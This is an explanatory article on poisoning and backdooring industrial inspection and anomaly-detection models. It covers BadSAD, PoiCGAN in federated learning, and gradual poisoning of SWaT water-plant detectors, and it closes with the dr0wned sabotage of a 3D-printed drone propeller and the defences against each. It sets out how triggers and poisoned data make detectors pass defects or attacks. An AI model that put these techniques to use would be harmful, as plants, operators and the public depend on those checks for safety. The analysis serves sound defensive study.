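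Independent relabelling can find the false labels, as long as the second inspector doesn't work for the same contractor. If 10% of the labels were altered, a random check of 50 pictures has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. But ordinary datasets contain errors too, so one wrong label is little evidence of tampering. The direction of the errors is more informative. Suppose a second inspector relabels 300 pictures and disagrees about the severity of 30 defects. If the original label was too mild in 28 of those cases, chance is a very poor explanation. The cause could still be innocent, such as vague instructions or a lenient labeller. The mill has to correct the labels whatever the cause, but comparing the labellers would help to identify it.

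### A backdoor that leaves the labels correct

Altered pictures had little effect on ordinary inspection in the steel experiments, but an attacker can also use them to plant a backdoor. In *BadSAD*, Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024) did this to DeepSAD without using any false labels. DeepSAD is an image anomaly detector that learns from many unlabelled pictures and a few labelled ones.

DeepSAD converts each picture into a list of numbers, which engineers can treat as a point in space. It calculates the centre *c* of the points for known normal pictures, and scores any new picture *X* by its squared distance from that centre:

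s(X) = ‖φ(X) − c‖²

Here φ(X) is the picture's point. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector reports the picture as abnormal. During training, each picture labelled normal adds its score to the penalty, and each picture labelled abnormal adds 1 divided by its score. A score of 4 adds 4 for a normal picture but only 0.25 for an abnormal one. To lower the penalty, the software moves the points for normal pictures towards the centre and those for abnormal pictures away from it.

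Cheng and colleagues assume that a company has hired a malicious contractor to train the model. The contractor adds small white squares to the corners of some normal pictures, which keep their correct label. The contractor also changes the penalty so that pictures with squares gather close to the normal ones and abnormal pictures do not move too far away. Adding white squares to an abnormal picture later moves its point inside the threshold, so the detector passes it.

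The researchers tested the attack on three standard sets of small pictures: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). One class, such as the digit 3 or ships, counted as normal and the other nine as abnormal. The table shows what share of the abnormal pictures with the trigger each model classified as normal, on average.

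| Model | Digits | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 2% | 27% |
| Squares on normal pictures, correct labels, ordinary training | 4% | 19% | 55% |
| Squares on abnormal pictures, false labels, ordinary training (BadNets) | 85% | 80% | 71% |
| Squares on normal pictures, correct labels, altered training (BadSAD) | 97% | 93% | 87% |

With ordinary training, altered pictures with correct labels had a modest effect, and about half of the 55% for photographs would have passed without any poisoning. False labels made the backdoor far more effective, and the attacker could avoid using them only by rewriting the training procedure. So the results fit those of the steel study, where the attacker changed only the data. However, the researchers in that study measured inspection accuracy, which a backdoor is meant to leave unchanged, so a perfect backdoor would have looked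 like an attack with little impact.

Attacks that use false labels can still fail. Cheng and colleagues also adapted two attacks with fainter triggers, Blended and WaNet, which label abnormal pictures containing the trigger as normal. These succeeded in only 5–30% of cases on average. Both sets of results warrant caution because the printed figures are identical for all ten digits, which is unlikely for triggers that work so differently.

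BadSAD made the detectors somewhat worse at their ordinary job, as measured by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a random abnormal picture gets a higher score than a random normal one. The AUC fell from 97.6% to 96.2% for digits, from 94.1% to 91.0% for clothing, and from 77.4% to 67.5% for photographs. Any comparison with a clean model would reveal the loss for photographs, but a company that has hired a contractor to train its model usually has no clean model. Lowering the alarm threshold didn't help. On the digits, the settings that kept normal detection at its best still let through more than 87% of the abnormal pictures with squares.

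None of these pictures came from a factory, and the researchers added the squares digitally. A real attacker would need to put stickers or paint on the defective parts, where a worker might see them, or edit the pictures as they leave the camera. An attacker who can edit the pictures hardly needs a backdoor, since they could replace a picture of a bad part with one of a good part. The attack makes most sense for someone who handles the parts but not the inspection computer, and who works with the contractor that trained the model.

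Part of the trigger can be enough. A single square in one corner fooled the photograph detectors in 61–99% of cases, depending on which class was normal, but it worked less than 20% of the time for most digits and most clothing. A company therefore has some chance of setting off a backdoor by accident or on purpose, for instance by putting stickers and paint marks on parts it knows are defective and checking whether the detector still rejects them.

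Object detectors can have backdoors too. *BadDet+* (2026), from researchers in Australia, cites attacks on them from as early as 2022 and lists two main aims, giving an object the wrong class and making it disappear from the results. In *ShrinkBox* (2025), the attacker trains a car's collision-avoidance system on pictures in which some cars carry a patch and are labelled with a smaller box, sized as if the car were 5 metres further away. The system estimates distance from the height of the box, so it then misjudges how close a car with the patch is. A mill that grades defects by box size also depends on the detector's measurement of the box.

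The attacker in *Mirage* (2026) has less access than the contractor in BadSAD. The target is a detector that recognises objects in three-dimensional laser scans. The attacker can add a limited number of scans with correct boxes and classes to the training data, but cannot influence the training itself. A data supplier, as well as a training contractor, could therefore plant a clean-label backdoor, at least in detectors for laser scans.

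Defences for object detectors are less developed. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), most methods for finding backdoors assume that a model gives one label per picture, and this assumption fails when a picture contains many objects. ODSCAN, made for object detectors, searches for a trigger that turns one particular class into another, so it fails if the attack involves no such pair of classes.

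### How several plants train one model

A company with several plants may use federated learning to train one inspection model without collecting every plant's pictures in one place. A central server sends the current model to the plants. Each plant trains it on its own pictures and returns an update, the list of changes to the parameters. The server combines the updates, usually by a weighted average:

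combined update = (n₁ × update₁ + n₂ × update₂ + … ) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … )

Here n₁ is the number of training pictures at plant 1, and so on. The server then adds the combined update to the model and starts another round. Since the server never receives the pictures or their labels, the people running it can't check them for false boxes.

Suppose five plants have 1,000 pictures each, and each sends a change to a single model parameter. Four honest plants send +0.9, +1.0, +1.0 and +1.1, and an attacker at the fifth sends −1. The average is +0.6 instead of about +1, so the model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If the attacker sends −6 instead, the average becomes −0.4 and the direction reverses. The attacker can also reverse the direction with a change of −1 by claiming to have 6,000 pictures, which raises the attacker's weight to 60% and brings the average to −0.2.

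An attack can also survive averaging without exaggerated changes if it targets something the other plants have little data on. If only one plant makes a part that suffers from hairline cracks, the others send changes close to 0 for the parameters that matter most for recognising these cracks. Averaging reduces the attacker's change of −1 to −0.2, but the other plants don't reverse it in later rounds, so after ten rounds the parameter has moved by −2.

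*Robust averaging* replaces the plain average with a calculation that extreme values can't dominate. One version takes the median, or middle value. For −6, +0.9, +1.0, +1.0 and +1.1, the median is +1.0, the same as it would be without the attacker's −6. Another version, the trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives +0.97. A third, Krum, compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to most of the others.

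These methods force the attacker to send updates that resemble honest ones. This gives less protection when the honest plants make different products or use different cameras, because their updates then differ widely and a harmful update can go unnoticed among them. Robust averaging can also discard honest information. If the plant with the hairline cracks is honest and sends +1 while the others send 0, the median is 0, and the shared model never learns to recognise the cracks.

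### PoiCGAN: an attack on shared inspection models

In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to get past such defences and tested it on industrial images. The attacker controlled 40% of the 20 sites in their experiments, with full access to the data and training there. The attacker also knew how the server combined updates and which defences it used, but could not interfere with the server or the honest sites. The attacker's aim was to make the shared model mistake one chosen class for another without changing its other answers.

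The researchers used three collections of pictures. NEU-CLS shows six types of defect on steel surfaces. InsPLAD-fault shows faults on power lines, such as rust and missing caps. The Kylberg collection shows textures of materials such as wood, stone and fabric. Without an attack, the models correctly classified 94.4% of the test pictures from NEU-CLS, 88.4% from InsPLAD-fault and 99.2% from Kylberg.

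On average the attack turned 84% of the test pictures from the chosen class into the wrong class that the attacker wanted. Three older attacks scored 16 to 31 percentage points lower. Average accuracy fell from 94.0% to 85.1%, a loss of 8.87 points, while the older attacks cost more than 20 points. (The abstract gives 83.97% as the improvement over the older attacks and 8.87% as an upper limit on the loss. According to the results, 83.97% is the success rate itself and the loss is an average, so some collections may have lost more.)

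The researchers then added a defence to each collection. Besides Krum, they used RLR, which adjusts how strongly the model follows updates when some look anomalous, and FLAME, which groups similar updates, limits their influence and adds noise.

| Pictures and defence | Success of PoiCGAN | Best older attack | Accuracy without attack or defence | Accuracy with PoiCGAN and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
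| Power lines, FLAME | 56.5% | 13.0% | 88.4% | 86.2% |
| Steel, RLR | 70.0% | 55.0% | 94.4% | 77.3% |
| Textures, Krum | 75.0% | 25.0% | 99.2% | 87.8% |

The defences stopped most of the older attacks but not PoiCGAN, whose updates looked more like honest ones. On the power-line pictures, with the models reduced to two dimensions, the average malicious model was about six times closer to the average honest model than in the older attacks.

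Still, the test was hard on the defences, because the server combined updates from only ten sites per round, and about four of those were malicious. Blanchard and colleagues, who published Krum in 2017, proved that it works if there are more than 2*f* + 2 updates, where *f* is the number of malicious ones. With ten updates, the proof covers at most three attackers. If the server picks the ten sites at random, malicious sites outnumber honest ones in about one round in twelve. The attack's success rate fell when the attacker controlled fewer sites. An outsider would have trouble breaking into eight of the 20 plants, but a firm that maintains the inspection computers at eight plants would already have access.

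Each defence was also tested on only one collection, and some of the tests were small. The success rates for the power lines correspond to counts out of 23 pictures. A rate of 56.5% therefore means 13 pictures, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 74%. Liu and colleagues did not test the attack against a server that checks each update using its own trusted pictures, a type of defence they mention in their review of earlier work.

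The results don't directly measure how often defective steel would pass as sound, because all six classes in the steel study are defects. The attack makes the model confuse one defect with another, such as a scratch with a patch. This matters if the mill scraps one kind and ships the other, but has little effect if it rejects both.

### Would a plant notice the lost accuracy?

A proper test would easily reveal a fall in accuracy from 94.0% to 85.1%. On the 540 pictures in the steel test set, the number of errors would rise from about 32 to about 80, and chance alone would seldom change it by more than 11. In the experiments, the attack began in round 50 of 200, so an engineer who tested the shared model after every round could compare later results with those from before the attack. If the attacker takes part from the first round, there are no earlier results to compare, and a company that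 has never had a better model may accept 85% as the best its plants can achieve together.

In daily production, whether people notice depends on which parts the model gets wrong. Suppose a plant makes a million parts a year and the additional errors are all good parts that the model rejects. At 8.87% of production, that is more than 240 false rejections a day, which somebody has to check. Even so, staff who already dismiss false alerts all day may blame the increase on a dirty lens or a change in the lighting. *AI and quality control*, an article from the University of Namur in Belgium, describes a production line where the existing inspection system raised so many false alerts that it constantly interrupted the staff who checked them.

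The additional errors are much harder to see if they fall only on defective parts. If 5,000 of the million parts are defective, as in the caliper example, 8.87% of those is about 440 parts a year, or just over one a day.

Breaking results down by class is the surest way to find an attack like PoiCGAN. In a test with six classes of equal size, an attack that misdirects 84% of one class can lower overall accuracy by up to 14 points. Much of the loss that Liu and colleagues measured may therefore consist of these misdirected pictures. The steel test set has 90 pictures of each defect, so a table of true against predicted classes would show about 76 pictures of one defect under the same wrong class. A worn lens or poor lighting is unlikely to produce that pattern.

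## Anomaly detectors trained on contaminated plant data: the water-treatment experiments

A steel mill can collect thousands of pictures of cracks, but few plants have recordings of sabotage, and none have recordings of faults that have never happened. A plant can instead train an *anomaly detector*, which learns only from records of normal operation and raises an alarm when new readings differ too much from them. These records have no individual labels for an attacker to falsify, but the detector treats everything in the training set as normal, including attack data added deliberately or by mistake.

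### How a detector learns what is normal

Much of the research uses data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that purifies water in six stages. The public dataset has 51 readings from sensors, pumps and valves, taken every second over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. In one kind of attack, a sensor reports a low level in a full tank, so the controller lets in more water until the tank overflows.

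Many detectors for such plants are *autoencoders*, neural networks that squeeze a set of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuild the readings from those numbers. An autoencoder can't keep every detail, so it learns regularities, such as that a tank's level rises while its inlet valve is open. It rebuilds readings badly if they break these regularities. The gap is the *reconstruction error*:

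error = largest difference between a reading and its rebuilt value, over all sensors

The detector raises an alarm if the error stays above a threshold for several readings in a row. Suppose engineers scale the readings so that normal ones lie between 0 and 1, and set the threshold at 0.2. A tank is 60% full, but a falsified sensor reading puts the level at 0.10. The autoencoder, which also receives the flow and valve readings, rebuilds the level as 0.50, so the error is 0.40, well above the threshold. But if the training data contain recordings of this attack, the network has been trained to rebuild them too. It might now rebuild the level as 0.25, and an error of 0.15 causes no alarm.

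Other detectors score a new record by its distance from past data. One common type uses the distance to the fifth-nearest record in the training set. If the training set contains five attack records similar to the new one, that distance falls close to zero, however many thousands of normal records the set also contains.

Attack data can also raise the threshold, much as a corrupted baseline widens the limits of a control chart. Suppose engineers choose the threshold so that 0.5% of the training records exceed it. If 1% of the records come from attacks and have the highest scores, half of the attack records fall below the threshold, along with every normal record.

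Engineers retrain these detectors because plants drift as equipment wears and materials change. They usually leave out any data that raised an alarm, which removes crude attacks but not gradual ones. Suppose the detector's expected level is 0.60. In each round the attacker reports a level 0.18 below the expected one, and retraining moves the expected level halfway towards the report. The expected level falls to 0.51, 0.42, 0.33 and then 0.24. After four rounds, a reported level of 0.10 is only 0.14 away and raises no alarm. But a true reading of 0.60 is now 0.36 away and does raise one. The attacker has to make the detector accept false readings without making it reject true ones, which is much harder than just shifting the expected level.

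### The first result: a detector that resisted

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested such gradual poisoning on an autoencoder. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector and its retraining schedule, and who could falsify a sensor's readings. The controller and the detector received the same false values. (An attacker who can replay old readings to the people or programs watching a plant, as the sabotage software Stuxnet did, has no need to poison a detector.)

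The researchers designed two ways to calculate the poison. The simpler one, interpolation, moves from normal readings towards the planned attack in the largest steps the detector will accept, with retraining after each step. The second works backwards through training to estimate how a change in the poison would affect the detector's error on the planned attack.

Neither poisoning method could hide any of the ten relevant SWaT attacks at full size. When the researchers shrank the attacks, four succeeded, but three of these failed once the detector also monitored two related sensors. The fourth had needed no poisoning because the detector's error on it was already below the threshold of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the researchers could not hide it.

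Kravchik and Shabtai suggested two reasons for this resistance. Physical laws tie a plant's readings together, so a false water level contradicts the flow and valve readings. The network was also small, and adjusting it to accept an attack spoiled its results on normal data. Most attacks also went far outside the normal range, which made poisoning harder. One false water level reached 1.8 on a scale where the training data ended at 1.

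### The reversal

By December 2020 the group had a different result. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) poisoned detectors so that they missed most of the attacks the researchers tried.

The most important difference was probably in the attack data. The SWaT recordings contain the false readings but not the true ones they replaced. The first study used these recordings as they were. For the second, the researchers altered recordings of normal operation in the same ways, so they knew the true values. They dropped three attacks on pressure and flow sensors, including the most extreme ones, and kept seven on water levels. None of the seven now changed a reading by more than the width of its normal range. The researchers also changed the network and the retraining procedure but did not test the changes separately,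 so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Interpolation hid all seven attacks when the detector examined two consecutive readings at a time, and six when it examined 10, 20 or 30, though these longer sequences usually required more poison. The largest number of poison samples, each a stretch of false readings, rose from 11 to 39. In many tests on artificial signals, the poison was several times larger than the original training set. A real attacker would have to send false readings for a long time, during which an operator might notice or the plant might drift and undo the effect.

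Kravchik and colleagues also tested defences. On the SWaT data they could lower the detector's threshold to 0.05 without causing false alarms, and a lower threshold made poisoning slower or impossible. Having the detector examine longer sequences reduced its F1 score only slightly, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. Running two detectors together, one with short sequences and one with long, worked well on artificial signals. One attack needed eight poison samples against the first detector alone, five against the other alone, and 62 against both together.

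These experiments used recorded data, which cannot react to false readings as a working plant does. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) therefore added a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, whose 20 controllers keep it stable. The controllers' responses to the false readings changed other readings and could shut the plant down before the attacker was ready, so the researchers had to train one model to predict how the other sensors would respond and another to predict shutdowns.

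They used these models to poison the detector for all four of their attacks, with 4 to 11 poison samples per attack. Without poisoning, the detector had given between 73 and 349 alerts per attack. After poisoning, it gave none for three of the attacks and 71 for the fourth, which came too late to prevent the shutdown.

Few outsiders could practise on an accurate simulation of the plant they want to attack. They would also need to know which detector it uses. On artificial signals, poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a convolutional network, a different kind of neural network, although it did reduce that network's error. Changing only the algorithm that trains the autoencoder gave less protection. Of 16 successful attacks, 13 still worked with one alternative algorithm and 9 with another. (These are counts from the published table. The text gives 32 successes,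 which would halve the rates.)

### Attack recordings filed as normal

A detector can also learn from attack data that nobody crafted to poison it. An engineer may merge two archives and forget to remove the data recorded during a past attack, or an insider may leave it in deliberately. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect on 11 detectors trained on SWaT data.

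For most detectors, the researchers divided 449,919 records at random, with 70% for training, 15% for choosing the alarm threshold and 15% for testing. The detectors trained only on the first group's normal records, of which there were about 277,000. The researchers contaminated this training set in three ways. *Random injection* added randomly chosen attack records. *Similarity-targeted injection* added the attack records closest to the average normal record. *Feature noise* slightly altered some of the normal records and added none. The number of added or altered records was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the training set. The researchers ran every combination three times with different random choices, for a total of 396 contaminated runs.

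The table gives each detector's results on clean data and its largest loss of F1 in any of the 12 conditions.

| Detector | How it judges a record | Clean F1 | Clean miss rate | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (LSTM-AE) | Rebuilds 30 consecutive records and measures the error | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Compares how crowded its surroundings are with those of its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
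| Angle-based detection (ABOD) | Checks whether its 10 neighbours lie all around it or off to one side | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder (AE) | Rebuilds a single record and measures the error | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Draws a boundary around nearly all the training data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
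| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Measures the distance from the main directions in which the data vary | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histograms (HBOS) | Adds up how rare each sensor's value is on its own | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor (CBLOF) | Sorts the data into eight clusters and measures the distance to a large one | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Counts how many random splits it takes to separate the record from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
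| Robust covariance (MCD) | Measures the distance from a compact core of the data | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Random injection at the 1% level reversed the ranking. F1 fell from 0.876 to 0.398 for LOF, from 0.848 to 0.335 for KNN, from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD and from 0.881 to 0.440 for LSTM-AE. In their worst conditions, LOF, KNN and ABOD scored between 0.20 and 0.22. Attacks make up 12.14% of the test records, so a detector that raised an alarm at every record would score about the same, 0.217.

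PCA, the one-class SVM, HBOS and isolation forest never lost more than 0.068. Stability alone is a poor basis for choosing among them, because isolation forest lost nothing, yet it missed 42% of attack records even when trained on clean data. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and SVM as a compromise. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with more than four minutes for KNN.

Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but the noise was weak. Its standard deviation was 15% of each sensor's own, and random noise of that size widens the overall spread of a sensor's readings by only about 1%. The experiment did not test an attack that steadily shifts a sensor's readings in one direction, which might do far more damage.

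Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm than random injection at low levels, but severely damaged LOF, KNN and ABOD at 10%. The size of the attack pool, about 38,000 records, may explain this. At the 1% level, the researchers added the 7% of the pool most similar to normal data, so the detectors learned little about the more unusual attacks. At 10%, they added 72% of the pool, which included most of the records that random injection would have added.

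### Why local methods break first

LOF, KNN and ABOD score each record by comparing it with a few neighbours, so a few attack records in the training data can change the score. The researchers trained these methods on 50,000 records drawn at random from the training set. If they drew the sample after adding the attack records, it would have contained about 500 of them at the 1% contamination level, an average of 14 for each of the 36 attacks. Five similar records are enough for KNN to score an attack as normal.

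The more stable methods summarise the data as a whole. If 1% of the records come from attacks, an average moves by only 1% of the distance between the normal records and the attacks. Isolation forest builds each of its 100 trees from 256 records, of which two or three would come from attacks. This explanation doesn't cover LSTM-AE, which uses no neighbours. A large neural network can learn many patterns, including rare ones. However, the researchers also tested LSTM-AE on sequences instead of single records, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

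Splitting the data at random probably exaggerates the weakness of the local methods. SWaT has a record for every second, so one second of an attack could go into the training set and the next into the test set. The contaminated detectors were often trained on near-copies of the attacks they were tested on. If a plant's archive contained last year's attack and this year's was different, KNN would find no such near-copies. The random split also inflates these methods' scores on clean data, because most normal test records have a near-copy in the training set.

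The researchers also tuned some detectors more than others. Of the nine that are not neural networks, they tuned only PCA and SVM. They tried hundreds of settings for the two autoencoders, choosing the final ones partly for how well they withstood contamination, yet contamination still reduced both autoencoders' performance much more than PCA's.

### PCA against an attacker who designs the data

PCA's small loss applies to attack records chosen at random or by a simple rule. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most and treats variation along them as normal. If a share *p* of the records lies at a distance *d* from the centre in some direction, the variance in that direction grows by roughly *p* × *d*². When 1% of the records lie three standard deviations away, the variance grows by 9%, and at ten standard deviations it doubles. An attacker who can choose the direction and the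 distance therefore needs few records to make a new direction look normal.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) poisoned the training data of a detector that monitored traffic on Abilene, a computer network with 12 main nodes. In the week before flooding one route with traffic, the attacker sent extra traffic along it in uneven amounts, adding more when the first link was already busy. The detector, which used principal component analysis (PCA), learned to treat large swings on the route as normal. Extra traffic averaging 10% raised the miss rate from 4% to 24%. When the attacker increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, the detector missed half of the floods.

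*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the full study, compared three ways of poisoning the detector and developed a defence that replaces PCA with a version less influenced by extreme records. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a later overview, reports that the rise with 10% extra traffic was from 3.67% to 28%. It also explains that the gradual attack worked even though the weekly retraining left out everything the detector had flagged.

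The 2009 and 2026 results are compatible because PCA can tolerate a small amount of misfiled attack data and still be vulnerable to an attacker who designs data to exploit it. Ozbek and colleagues make no claim about such attackers, and they tested only one plant. They also assume that the company has clean, correctly labelled attack data for choosing each detector's threshold. If those data also contain misfiled attack records, the detectors could do worse than in the benchmark.

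### From attack alarms to defective products

Many inspection systems also learn only from good products, because defects are rare and varied, so the same kind of contamination can affect them. If someone files pictures of cracked calipers among the good ones, a model that compares each new picture with the most similar training pictures will match a new cracked caliper to the misfiled ones and pass it. Retraining the model on products it has passed also adds the defects it missed to the training set.

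The contamination levels tested may not apply to the earlier caliper example, where 0.5% of the parts are defective. Even if the company filed all of them as good, contamination would be only half the lowest level that Ozbek and colleagues tested. To reach 1%, an attacker would have to copy records or add defective parts from elsewhere. But a targeted attack needs less contamination, since a few dozen pictures of one kind of crack could be enough to mislead a method that relies on five neighbours.

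The F1 scores don't carry over either, because they depend on how common the attacks or defects are. PCA's clean results imply that it caught 69% of attack records and raised false alarms on about 0.14% of normal ones. With the same rates and only 0.5% of records abnormal, its F1 would be about 0.71 instead of 0.81.

A missed record also matters less in a water plant than in caliper inspection. The attacks in SWaT lasted about 25 minutes on average, or 1,500 records, and an operator may need only one run of alarms to respond. A detector that misses 31% of the records may therefore still catch most of the attacks. A caliper usually goes through inspection only once, so a single miss can let a defective one leave the factory.

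Pictures of parts also lack some of the structure that made poisoning difficult in the first SWaT study. A false water level is inconsistent with the flow into the tank, whereas a crack in one caliper has no bearing on how the next one should look. Detectors that monitor a factory's machines do benefit from physical relationships between readings, such as the one between cutting force and motor current. But they monitor the process rather than the product, so the readings may be normal when a machine accurately makes a part from an altered design.

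## An altered design file: the 3D-printed propeller

A 3D printer builds a part from thin layers of material, so it can make internal shapes that neither a cutting tool nor a measuring probe could reach. In *dr0wned*, Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2016) used this to crash a drone. They broke into a computer, altered the design of a propeller, printed it and flew the drone until the propeller broke. Lynn (2016), in *Researchers Hack 3D Printer to Sabotage a Drone*, points out that earlier researchers had tackled single steps of such an attack and assumed that the others were possible. The propeller showed that a sabotaged part can fail in use, after the jet-engine bracket had shown that one can pass inspection.

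### A weakness that lasts until take-off

The imagined victim was a hobbyist who prints replacement propellers on a $1,250 desktop printer and uses the same computer for email and games. The researchers played an attacker with ordinary hacking skills, a good knowledge of 3D printing and enough money to buy the same printer and drone. They used a phishing email to take control of the computer, copied the propeller's design file, built a hidden weakness into the copy and replaced the original with it.

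The new propeller had to look normal, fit the drone and survive take-off before it broke. The researchers considered the stresses too hard for such an attacker to calculate, so they worked by trial and error. They printed a propeller from each altered design and ran it alongside an ordinary one on a drone taped to a table. Some weaknesses had no useful effect, and others broke the propeller within seconds of normal running. An ordinary printed propeller ran for more than five minutes at over 15,000 revolutions per minute, while a sabotaged one broke after about ten seconds at 10,457.

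For the final test, the researchers fitted the drone with one sabotaged propeller and three ordinary ones. The drone climbed and descended three times without trouble. On the fourth rapid climb, 1 minute and 43 seconds into the flight, the sabotaged propeller broke and the drone fell. The crash destroyed the camera and one motor and cracked the casing. Lynn puts the loss at $1,000, although the researchers' paper gives the drone's price as about $500.

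Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2017), in the conference version of the paper, present the attack as a new kind of sabotage that shortens a part's fatigue life, which is how long it lasts under repeated loading. Three good climbs followed by a failure fit that description, but the fourth climb may have been harder than the others. To find out, the researchers would have had to fly several identical propellers under the same load and compare how long they lasted. They also show how a worm, a program that spreads by itself, could make the same change to similar design files on other computers. However, a weakness tuned to one propeller might make another fail immediately or not at all.

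### Why a part can match its drawing and still be weak

Inspectors mostly check a part's dimensions and surface, but its strength depends on how much intact material inside carries the load. Suppose a joint with a cross-section of 20 mm² carries 100 newtons, so the average stress is 5 newtons per mm². If a hidden defect removes half of the cross-section, the stress doubles to 10 newtons per mm². A material that breaks at 30 still has a threefold margin, so the part passes a test at twice its normal load.

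Repeated loading is less forgiving. For many materials, engineers estimate fatigue life with a formula of this form:

number of load cycles before failure = C ÷ (stress)ᵐ

C and m are constants that engineers measure for each material. If m is 5, doubling the stress divides the life by 2⁵, or 32, so a part that should last 10,000 hours fails after about 310. Yampolskiy told Dark Reading, in *How To Crash A Drone By Hacking Its 3D Propeller Design*, that parts with such defects "can pass mechanical tests". ASME's *3D Printing Hack Downs Drone* reports that he considers it impractical to design every part with a larger safety margin because of the added size, weight and cost.

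A 3D printer also creates the material as it builds the shape. A machinist starts with a block of metal that the supplier can test beforehand. The strength of a printed part, however, depends on temperatures, speeds and how well each layer sticks to the last, so two parts with identical surfaces can differ in strength even if neither has a gap inside. In one experiment in the Virginia Tech dissertation *Cyber-Physical Security for Additive Manufacturing Systems*, a void hidden in a design file caused a test piece to deform permanently at a 14% lower load, and the operators did not notice the change.

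Weighing the printed part detects the cruder attacks. Hasan, Sternhagen and Roy (2026), in *Engineering Attack Vectors and Detecting Anomalies in Additive Manufacturing*, made two printers deposit too little plastic, and the parts weighed 21% and 28% less than normal ones. But Ali, Cano and Ahmed (2025), in *Machine learning-based early detection of malicious G-code manipulations in 3D printing*, describe attacks that move material within a layer without changing the total weight.

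### Rating the difficulty of an attack

Belikovetsky and colleagues also proposed a way to rate how difficult an attack is, so that defenders can look for the easiest attacks, which are therefore the most likely. A way of breaking in gets 1 to 3 points each for the hacking skill it takes, the access it requires and how specialised its tools are. A way of weakening the part gets 1 to 3 points each for the knowledge it takes of 3D printing and of engineering or materials. All factors have equal weight. A colour-coded table then combines every way of breaking in with every way of weakening the part.

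By these rules, the phishing email scores about 3 out of 9, the minimum, because it came from outside and used common tools. The hidden weakness might score 4 out of 6, since the researchers understood the printing process well but had to find the right change by experiment. So the attack looks easy to start and moderately hard to complete, as it was in practice.

The rating leaves out much of the work, however. It gives no points for repeated trials or the equipment to run them. The printer and drone cost less than $2,500 together, but someone who wanted to sabotage a turbine blade would need a turbine to test it on. The rating also omits the difficulty of passing inspection, which hardly mattered for a hobbyist who only looks at the propeller. Because the points are added up, an easy step can offset a very hard one, even though the attack fails if any step fails.

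### What each check uses as its reference

As with the caliper, a check on a printed part works only if the attacker has not changed the reference the part is compared against. The table shows which checks could work in principle, depending on where the attacker interferes.

| What the attacker alters | Signature on the design file | Power use compared with the instructions | Sound compared with a trusted print | Scan compared with the signed design | Test to destruction |
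|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The design, before the designer signs it | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The design, after signing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The machine instructions | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The printer's built-in software | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A digital signature is a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The propeller attack belongs in the second row, so a signature from the designer would have exposed it if the hobbyist's software had checked the file just before printing. According to Hasan and colleagues, most printers' control software doesn't verify uploaded files or keep their digital fingerprints.

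Ali and colleagues object that signatures and fingerprints assume the file was good to begin with. They trained models to recognise sabotage in the instructions without comparing them to an original. Their best F1 scores were 91.3% for attacks on the flow of plastic and between 81.6% and 99.3% for changes to temperatures, fan speed and layer height. Harmless files can look suspicious, because designers sometimes vary a part's density on purpose and different versions of the same software produce different temperature patterns from one design. The models might also miss an attack like the one on the propeller, because its instructions accurately translated a bad design and may not have contained any of the patterns the models learn to find.

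### Monitoring the printer

A printer's motors make sounds and draw current in a pattern that depends on the part. *Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks in Additive Manufacturing using Digital Audio Signing* (2017) explains how to use the sound to detect attacks. Someone records a trusted print, and software reduces each short stretch of the recording to a fingerprint and attaches the fingerprints to the signed instructions. During later prints, an app waits for a start marker, then compares the new sound with the fingerprints, stretch by stretch. Factories that print the same part can also compare fingerprints, and a factory whose fingerprints differ from the rest may have a compromised printer.

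Early results were excellent but came from few machines. *See No Evil, Hear No Evil, Feel No Evil, Print No Evil?* reports 100% accuracy in detecting faulty prints on three 3D printers and one computer-controlled cutting machine, using sound, machine motion and material analysis. However, the timing of two prints of the same file is never identical, and *A Practical Side-channel Based Intrusion Detection System for Additive Manufacturing Systems* found that even tiny random delays can make comparisons between their recordings fail. Its remedy, a program named NSYNC, keeps realigning the two recordings. A project summary, *Trustworthy Cyber Physical Additive Manufacturing with Untrusted Controllers*, reports an accuracy of 0.99 for NSYNC and between 0.50 and 0.88 for earlier detectors. If half of the test prints were good, guessing would also achieve 0.50.

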